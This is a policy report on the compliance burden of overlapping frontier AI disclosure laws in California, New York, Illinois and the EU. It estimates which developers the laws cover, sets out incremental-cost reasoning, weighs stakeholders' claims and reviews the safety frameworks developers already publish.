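# The compliance cost of overlapping frontier AI disclosure laws

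## The laws, the developers they cover and the cost to be measured

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to document how they manage severe risks, publish much of that documentation, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on a somewhat larger group of developers, and members of Congress have written two federal versions. A company that offers one of these models across the United States and Europe is subject to all four enacted laws. Opponents regard the overlap as a heavy burden, while supporters reply that the few companies concerned already do most of what the laws require. Testing either claim requires knowing which companies the laws cover and what counts as a cost of each additional overlapping law.

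### The four laws

California acted first among the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. A risk is "catastrophic" under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion, because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Each new model also needs a transparency report, the legally required version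 of a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026. The amending text from the New York State Senate repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article. Much of that article comes from California's SB 53, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces both the framework and the transparency-report provisions to that law.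 New York differs from California in setting a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, requiring large developers to renew an ownership statement every two years, and creating an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The eventual cost of compliance is hard to estimate because this office may add reporting duties. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini regards it as largely a copy of the other two laws with an audit added. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, ownership statements and whistleblower protections begin. Large developers do not need a framework or an annual independent third-party audit until January 1, 2028. From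 2027, however, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework. Presumably the framework that the company already publishes for California will fill the gap.

The EU's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is older and broader than the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two tiers of duty for general-purpose models. The lower tier requires technical documentation and a copyright policy. The upper tier, for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, adds model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act words these duties loosely and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation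 and harm to fundamental rights, which the state laws do not. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, before any of the state laws took effect.

### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment on June 4, 2026. The draft would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frontier AI frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies that breach its safety requirements would be liable for up to $1 million a day. The draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A document from Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the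 draft would "federalize". State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower, stand-alone bill, followed on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to the larger draft. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California and New York do not require such an audit, but a large developer that operates in Illinois will need one from 2028 in any case.

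At the start of December 2026, both remain proposals. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still described the federal government as grappling with questions that California had begun to answer.

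A federal law's effect on cost would depend heavily on whether it replaced the state laws or added to them. The June draft would replace them, at least for its three years. Even without preemption, each of the three state laws lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept only a standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own.

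### Which companies the laws reach

The state laws apply the same two tests, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Illinois also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training ends. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has the most extensive duties. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as any person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. For an AI laboratory inside a large technology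 group, the revenue test therefore includes the whole group's revenue.

The revenue test is meant to spare smaller firms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained in an October analysis of SB 53. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet objections from the bill's opponents. A frontier developer below the threshold does not need a framework, but it must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. There are probably few such developers. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models at this scale, according to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, and one with that budget and little revenue is most likely a well-funded newcomer.

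No authority has yet published a list of the companies covered, so their number must be estimated. The CSIS study gives the most specific estimate, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. By that count, the state laws would cover two companies.

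The count of two is better treated as a minimum, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they use, and an outside group can place a model above the line only when it has enough evidence. The CSIS study discusses Mythos, the Anthropic model whose reported ability to find software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release, yet Mythos is not among the three. The study also gets some points of law wrong. It puts the start of SB 53 in January 2027, a year too late, and it treats the revenue line as a condition for any coverage, when the line only separates the fuller duties from the lighter ones.

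Counting firms in the industry gives a higher number than counting from measured models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten in a June proposal. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that only a few companies may meet the thresholds now, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030. The Carnegie range predates SB 53 and does not apply its revenue test, so five to ten is only a rough working figure for large frontier developers. Published evidence places OpenAI and xAI in this group. Anthropic and Google very probably belong to it too, and Meta and Microsoft plausibly do. The same figure should serve for all three states, since their thresholds are identical and a model on general release in the United States will be used in each.

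The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. Epoch's figures put around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26, which makes about eighteen with the three larger ones. The number of companies must be smaller, because some have several models on the list, though the European AI Office can also designate models below the threshold. Any developer above the states' computing threshold is also covered by the EU's rules if it offers its model in Europe. A developer whose largest model falls between the two thresholds faces only the European duties, so it has no overlap with the American laws.

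| Law | Takes effect | Computing threshold | Revenue test | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2025 | 10^25 operations, or designation | None | Developers of about 18 models |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the fullest duties | Five to ten large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the fullest duties | As California |
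| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the fullest duties | As California |

Better numbers will come from Illinois, where large developers must file an ownership statement from January 2027 and the state's emergency management agency must publish the names of those that file. The thresholds may also change. California's Department of Technology is to recommend revisions, but only the legislature can act on them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the department must consider how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it and how far outsiders can verify the answer. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the choice of which companies to cover among the open design questions.

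### Incremental cost

Suppose that a company already complies with California's law when New York's takes effect. The cost of New York's law to that company is the extra work it causes, and this may be much less than the work of complying with New York's law from a standing start. The usual name for the extra is incremental cost. To define it one needs a baseline, meaning what the developer would do if the law in question did not exist. Let B stand for everything that a developer does anyway, and let R1, R2 and so on up to Rn stand for the duties in successive laws. The incremental cost of law n is then:

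cost(B and R1 to Rn together) − cost(B and R1 to Rn−1 together)

"Together" means that a task counts once toward each cost, even if it appears in two of the laws or in one of the laws and in B.

Suppose a company is subject to three laws, each of which would take 1,000 staff hours to comply with if it were the only one. For each law, 800 of those hours go to work that all three require in the same form, and 200 go to requirements unique to that law. Adding the three laws separately gives 3,000 hours. But the company does the common work only once, so the true total is 800 + (3 × 200), or 1,400 hours, which is less than half the separate sum.

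The total falls further if the company was already doing some of the shared work voluntarily. If the baseline covers 600 of the 800 shared hours, the laws together add 800 hours. If it covers all 800, they add 600.

| Invented example: hours added | Baseline covers none of the shared work | Baseline covers 600 shared hours | Baseline covers all 800 shared hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
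| Second law | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Third law | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All three | 1,400 | 800 | 600 |

In the left-hand column, the first law looks five times as costly as the third, even though the two make equal demands. This is only because of their order. If the third law had come first, it would have been assigned the 1,000 hours. The total is the same in any order, because the successive differences add up to cost(B and R1 to Rn together) minus cost(B). But any statement of what a single law costs needs to specify which laws came before it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on the same day, so their order is a matter of convention. Taking New York first is the natural choice, because it legislated first.

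The example can be extended to preemption by supposing a federal law, also invented, that requires the same 800 shared hours and 200 of its own. Adding it to the three state laws would raise the left-hand total to 1,600 hours, while replacing them with it would lower the total to 1,000, a saving of 400. Replacement would also save 400 hours in the other two columns, cutting 800 hours to 400 and 600 hours to 200. As long as the baseline covers only shared work, what developers already do affects how much the laws cost but not how much a single national law would save. That saving depends on how much the state laws differ from one another. Someone could therefore believe that the burden is small and comes mostly from duplication, or that it is large and preemption would barely reduce it.

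Real laws overlap less neatly than those in this invented example, so a developer has to compare the texts, decide whether a report written for one state will satisfy another, and track two sets of deadlines. This work is part of the later law's incremental cost. If it took 50 hours for each law after the first, the total in the example would rise from 1,400 hours to 1,500. Illinois's statute makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, so complying with California's law does not by itself excuse a developer in Illinois. But the Illinois statute does allow a developer to include the contents of its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card, so one document can serve several states.

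The baseline is harder to establish than the overlap because nobody can observe it directly. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, which would put those companies toward the right of the table. But a company may well have adopted a practice partly because it expected a law to require it. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on the European code, the state bills and the industry's own frameworks between 2023 and 2025. A framework that a large developer published in the United States after January 1, 2026 is poor evidence of what it would do voluntarily, since SB 53 already required one. The same framework is good evidence of the baseline for New York's law, because the developer has to do the work California requires with or without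 that law. The baseline can also change. Without a law, a company under competitive pressure might have let its safety reports become less detailed. If so, the law's incremental cost rises over the years while its text stays the same, because the law holds the company to its earlier practice.

### Whose cost, and over what period

Some of the work happens once. A company writes its first framework, sets up a channel for incident reports and works out which of its employees the whistleblower rules protect. The recurring work consists of a yearly review of the framework, a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, a summary every three months of the risks from the company's internal use of its models and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. If 900 of the 1,400 hours in the invented example were set-up work and 500 recurred every year, the company would spend 1,400 hours in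 the first year and 500 in each later year, or 3,400 over five years. Treating 1,400 hours as the annual cost would more than double the long-run figure. Part of the recurring work also depends on how many models a company releases, so a developer that releases more models will spend more hours on compliance under identical rules.

Cost per firm and cost to the industry also need to be estimated separately. At 1,400 hours each, five companies would spend 7,000 hours and ten would spend 14,000, so any industry total depends on how many companies the laws cover, which is uncertain. Multiplying also assumes that every company starts from the same baseline. A newcomer with no safety documentation belongs in the left-hand column of the table and an established laboratory perhaps in the right-hand one, in which case the same three laws would take the newcomer more than twice as many hours. A sound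 industry figure adds up each company's cost, calculated from its own baseline and only the laws that apply to it.

Governments bear costs too. California's Office of Emergency Services, the new office in New York and the Illinois agency all need staff to receive and review reports. Illinois charges each large developer a pro rata share of what it spends on administering the law, and a summary of New York's amending bill on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 describes similar assessments, which are fees a regulator charges the companies it oversees to fund its work. An assessment moves a cost from taxpayers to developers without creating a new one, so adding the agency's budget to the companies' fees would count the same money twice. With more developers, each one pays less, but the industry's total stays the same. If an agency spent a hypothetical $1 million a year, ten developers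 would owe $100,000 each, and five would owe $200,000 each.

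## What opponents and supporters of the laws say about the burden

Trade associations, investors, legislators and AI companies have seldom estimated the size of the burden in their public statements about these laws. They have mostly described it with adjectives, from "crushing" to "minimal". Many of them wrote while the bills were still changing, and some of the best-known objections concern provisions that legislators later removed. The only widely used percentage, a claim that AI rules add 17 percent to costs, comes from a 2021 study of a different kind of regulation.

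### Trade associations and investors

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations warned that SB 53 risked "substantial compliance costs" for some developers, but gave no figure. Their warning appeared in a letter that California Assembly analysts printed in July 2025. At the time, the bill required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail" and to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. They asked legislators to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on model cards, the descriptions they already published with their models, plus a short summary of evaluations. This request is better evidence about cost than the warning because it implies that developers were already doing much of the work. Legislators kept the report but accepted a system card or model card that contains the required information.

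By September the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to SB 53 in a joint letter printed by the California Assembly. Their remaining complaints about cost apply to the law as enacted. The associations saw no need for a summary of internal risks every three months and wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, because a paperwork error could bring a fine of up to $1 million. Only the effort a company spends on avoiding such a fine counts as a compliance cost, not the fine itself. The associations also objected that the bill left out small developers of powerful models, but including them would have put more companies under the law.

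The letter again contained no estimate of the burden. But two of its three signatories, TechNet and CCIA, had previously told the Commerce Department that its 5,000-hour estimate for a proposed reporting rule was too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025).

Other objections to SB 53 apply less well to the enacted law. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the August version "extremely prescriptive and complex". BSA (2025) objected to independent audits, due to start in 2030, and to a definition of critical safety incident so broad that an employee's accidental access to a model could count. Legislators removed the audits and narrowed the definition to unauthorized access that causes death or injury. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, predicted "impractical burdens" and a heavy load on startups,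 but the law does not cover startups below its computing threshold. The group's letter, which the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) printed that September, also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that appeared in neither the July nor the September text.

Much of the early opposition in New York was about liability. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CCIA (2025) concentrated on developers' liability for what other people do with their models. Before any state had enacted a frontier law, NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, predicted that a web of state laws would create an "untenable compliance nightmare". The AI Alliance, which includes IBM,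 Meta and Oracle, complained about paperwork, telling legislators that the required safety protocol would add "layers of busy work" (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). That complaint still has some force because the final Act requires a similar document, the frontier AI framework.

Investors and startup groups used stronger language. Empire Report New York's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* warned that the New York bill's liability and audit provisions would place a "crushing burden" on open-source development, and the American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned of "crushing costs on startups". The startup investor Y Combinator had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.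 These complaints do not describe the New York law that takes effect in January, because Governor Hochul's negotiations removed the bar on release and lowered the fines, the final Act requires no audit, and its fullest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The objection to audits now matters mainly for Illinois. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* that a permanent audit requirement would create "rigid compliance costs" without making models safer, but he did not estimate those costs either.

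Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, makes a more careful case against the enacted New York law. In *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (January 2026), she accepts that New York and California cover the same companies and define catastrophic harm in similar terms. But she objects that a developer must still make duplicate filings, meet two incident deadlines, disclose its owners to New York and help pay for that state's new office. She calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

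Omaar is right that New York's law adds to compliance costs, but she does not say by how much. The differences she lists might take a company's lawyers a few days a year, which would have a negligible effect on safety research, or they might occupy several employees full time. She also argues that if New York's shorter deadline is better, California's must be inadequate, and if it is not better, New York had no reason to depart from California's. This is an argument for a single national rule, and it would hold even if the duplication cost almost nothing. Unlike the investors, Omaar expects the law to burden the most successful American firms most, and the revenue threshold supports her.

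### The 17 percent figure

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (January 2026) stated that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, citing only "industry estimates". Its examples, none of which involves a frontier disclosure law, were hiring software, California's privacy rules and a driverless-vehicle startup that had budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per deployment. The App Association (2025) traced the 17 percent figure more accurately to an EU-funded study, but used it to argue against state AI laws in general. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives the figure as "up to 17%" for the EU's AI Act alone and says that the need to comply in several jurisdictions amplifies it.

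The number comes from a cost model in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission. Marino and Lane credit it to another team member, Moritz Laurer, and colleagues. The model estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission was planning for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that came to include software for assessing students. It used a reference system that costs €170,000 to develop. The team listed the tasks each requirement would involve, estimated the minutes for each task and charged the time at €32 an hour. This gave about 343 hours of work, or €10,977. Extra staff, security testing and purchased data added €18,300, for a yearly total of €29,277, or 17.22 percent of the development cost.

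| Requirement in the 2021 study | Yearly cost | Share of total | Comparable duty in the state disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% | None |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% | In part, the frontier AI framework |
| Information for users and the public | €3,627 | 12% | In part, the transparency report |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% | None |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% | No set standard; developers describe and follow their own methods |

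The full 17 percent applies only to a company that does none of this work already. After allowing for existing practice and learning over time, Renda and colleagues estimated that the cost would fall to €18,629, or 11 percent, by 2025. They assumed that existing practice could cover at most half the cost and placed the information technology industry at that maximum from the start, which implies about 8.6 percent for a typical company in the industry. But 17 percent could be too low for an unprepared company with a high-risk product, because it excludes the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and they estimated that certifying a system would add another 10 to 14 percent of its development cost.

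Within months, the figure was being used without these conditions. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, where Omaar now writes, published a report by Ben Mueller, which ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) introduces. Mueller treated 17 percent as an overhead on all AI spending and put the cost to Europe at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of the total, and that few companies would start from nothing. With both corrections, the original team's yearly estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion.

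Mueller replied that his figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The dispute was about the baseline, as it is with the frontier laws. Omaar does not use the 17 percent figure.

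The €29,277 figure cannot be applied to frontier disclosure laws, partly because the duties differ. Nearly two-thirds of it pays for human oversight and for robustness and accuracy, and the state laws set no standard for either. The two cost items that resemble disclosure total €8,017, or 4.7 percent of the reference system's cost.

Even 4.7 percent would be meaningless for a frontier model, because documentation costs do not rise in proportion to computing costs. Seventeen percent of the cost of a €170 million model would be about €29 million. If the compliance bill stayed at €29,277, its share would be 0.017 percent. Neither estimate is realistic, since a frontier developer's safety documentation surely takes more than 343 hours, but a method that allows answers a thousandfold apart cannot be used to estimate the cost. Marino and Lane's point about several jurisdictions also holds only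 where the laws require different work.

### Supporters' claims

SB 53's sponsors offered no measurements of the burden either. The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and Encode (2025), another sponsor, sent a similar letter in August. As evidence, they cited developers' existing voluntary safety commitments, including those announced at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A promise to publish a safety framework is weaker evidence of what companies already do than a published framework, and neither shows how much work a legal requirement would add.

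The sponsors, like their opponents, were describing an earlier version of the bill. Their letter says incident reports go to the Attorney General, but under the final law they go to the Office of Emergency Services. The August version also still included the audits that BSA opposed, so the bill the sponsors called minimal was more demanding than the final law. Their promise of "no burden on smaller companies" was slightly overstated, because frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have the lighter duties.

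In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that the signatures disproved claims that companies could not follow such rules (*Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). The signatures are good evidence that the companies thought the code workable, but weak evidence that it is cheap to follow, because the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign, and the code may simply be the easiest way to comply. The code also differed from that summer's version of the RAISE Act, which could have prohibited a model's release. The European work matters more for the incremental cost of the New York law, because a developer that already assesses severe risks and reports incidents under EU law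 has less left to do for New York, provided that it can reuse the work.

Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the two laws in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Carnegie Endowment, February 2026). They found that New York had copied many of California's provisions and that the core transparency requirements were identical. They concluded that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that advocates of federal preemption had predicted.

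This conclusion is compatible with most of what Omaar wrote a few weeks earlier. Both articles describe two similar laws with a few differences. Omaar objects to any duplication, while Phillips-Robins and Singer ask whether it is substantial, and neither article measures it. Phillips-Robins and Singer could test a specific prediction, that states would produce a thicket of conflicting frontier rules, and for California and New York it had failed. They were prudent to write "yet," because New York's law had not taken effect and its new office can add reporting duties. Illinois enacted an audit requirement five months later.

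### What the covered companies say

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. In a letter printed in the September California Assembly analysis, the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also warned that without legal requirements, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That warning implies that these practices cost money, even though many companies already follow them.

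OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 (reproduced with a commentary in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) proposes that Congress adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The federal law would include published frameworks, transparency reports and a yearly independent audit. It would also require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, which none of the state laws requires.

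The blueprint describes the state laws as "harmonized", whereas NetChoice describes a compliance nightmare. OpenAI had a reason to stress the laws' agreement, since it wanted Congress to copy them. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, is less sure that the laws fit together. She observes that the state, European and voluntary schemes use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so combining them would be a substantial project.

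On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. Its support for audits conflicted with the position of its trade association, BSA, which had called mandatory audits premature a year earlier.

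A company will support even an expensive law if it expects to gain more than it pays, so such endorsements don't show that the laws are cheap. For example, a developer should support a federal law that costs it $2 million a year if the law replaces state duties that cost it $3 million, even if it considers both amounts excessive. An established developer might also support a law that costs it $1 million and a new competitor $5 million, for the competitive advantage alone. These amounts are invented, but the motives are plausible, and they apply differently to each endorsement.

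No other state had a frontier AI law in September 2025, so Anthropic's endorsement could not have been an attempt to replace one. Anthropic may have endorsed the law because compliance would cost it little, because it wanted competitors bound by the same rules, or both, and it gave both reasons in its letter. The second reason makes sense only if the law would cost some competitor something, now or later. The endorsement is therefore evidence of a low cost for Anthropic, but not much evidence of the cost for a developer with weaker safety practices.

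OpenAI's blueprint is weaker evidence of a low cost because it also proposes preemption. It suggests that paperwork is not the company's main worry, since OpenAI volunteered for a federal evaluation that the states do not require. But Khan notes that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. She also warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

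The September endorsement is even weaker evidence of what an audit costs, because OpenAI very probably faced the Illinois audit anyway. If one audit could satisfy both laws, the federal mandate would add little to OpenAI's costs while extending the requirement to any competitor the Illinois law does not cover.

Opposition is just as hard to interpret, because a company that expects to spend little on compliance may still fight a bill over liability, trade secrets or fear of stricter amendments later. The most useful statements from either side identify a practice that outsiders can check. Anthropic's letter, for example, cites its system cards and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company evaluates and reduces risks as its models become more capable. The letter adds that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar approaches.

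## What developers already publish

All six companies most likely to count as large frontier developers had published a frontier AI framework before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Supporters are right that the main document the law requires already existed. However, the frameworks differed greatly in detail. Some duties, such as sending the state a regular summary of risks, also had no obvious voluntary equivalent.

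### The record by company

AI companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The framework dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks up to the summer of 2026. The last column gives each company's position on the EU's Code of Practice as of August 2025, when the European Commission listed the signatories.

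| Developer | First framework | New framework documents for 2026 | System cards before 2026 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 19, 2025; three revisions by July 2026) and five new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Signed in full |
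| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Revised framework (April 2026) | Yes, as model cards | Signed in full |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Renamed framework (December 30, 2025), revised in June 2026 | Irregular | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Yes, as model cards | Not signed |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Revised framework (February 2026) | Yes, as model cards | Signed in full |

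xAI's record on system cards is irregular because it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. Its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nobody appears to have compiled a dated list of system cards, or of the transparency reports that SB 53 has required since January. The record for individual models is therefore much less complete than the record for frameworks.

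Anthropic and xAI both published new frameworks in the last two weeks of 2025. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document and kept its older policy. Zhu found that the new document's rules on revisions follow SB 53 almost word for word. But the document's risk tiers also cover harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. Manipulation is one of four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always assess, according to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University. Anthropic therefore appears to use one document for both laws, which is direct evidence that some of the work overlaps.

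The other four companies entered 2026 with their existing frameworks. Meta's was eleven months old, and the company did not replace it until April. Meta may have thought the old text was good enough, or may not yet have considered itself a large frontier developer. The same explanations are possible for Amazon and NVIDIA, which published frameworks in February 2025 and had not issued newer versions when Zhu compiled the collection.

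### How complete the documents were

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, scoring each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them for consistency. The overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts.

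| Developer | Overall | Governance | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
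| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

SaferAI's scores are more useful for comparing developers and finding the topics on which each had written little than for estimating how much work SB 53 left them. Google's 20 percent, for example, does not mean that it had 80 percent of that work left. SaferAI deliberately set an ambitious benchmark, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no standard for how good that approach must be. The scores also cover only written commitments, so a company with careful procedures and a brief document would score poorly.

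Companies' disclosures vary most on governance. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company ensures that it follows its own procedures, according to DLA Piper (2025). Anthropic had described in detail an executive post with that responsibility, while seven of the twelve companies had written nothing about internal audit. If Google, at 12 percent, already had suitable arrangements, it needed only to write them down, which might take days; otherwise, it had to create them or publish a visibly weak description.

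Official findings from 2025 also qualify the claim that developers already did most of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled industry norms for transparency. It listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas with too little information. In SB 53 itself, the legislature similarly found that, although the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently (text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of legal rules and example cases).

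No published study appears to have checked developers' frameworks against the list of topics in SB 53. The closest to a review since the law took effect is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so a framework without one could still comply.

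### Duties met, partly met and new

Together, the record and the scores allow a rough sorting of what SB 53 asks of a large frontier developer.

| Duty under SB 53 | Practice before 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | All six had one | Met |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Most published system cards or model cards; xAI omitted one for Grok 4 | Mostly met |
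| Describe governance, security of unreleased models and incident response | Detail varied widely | Partly met |
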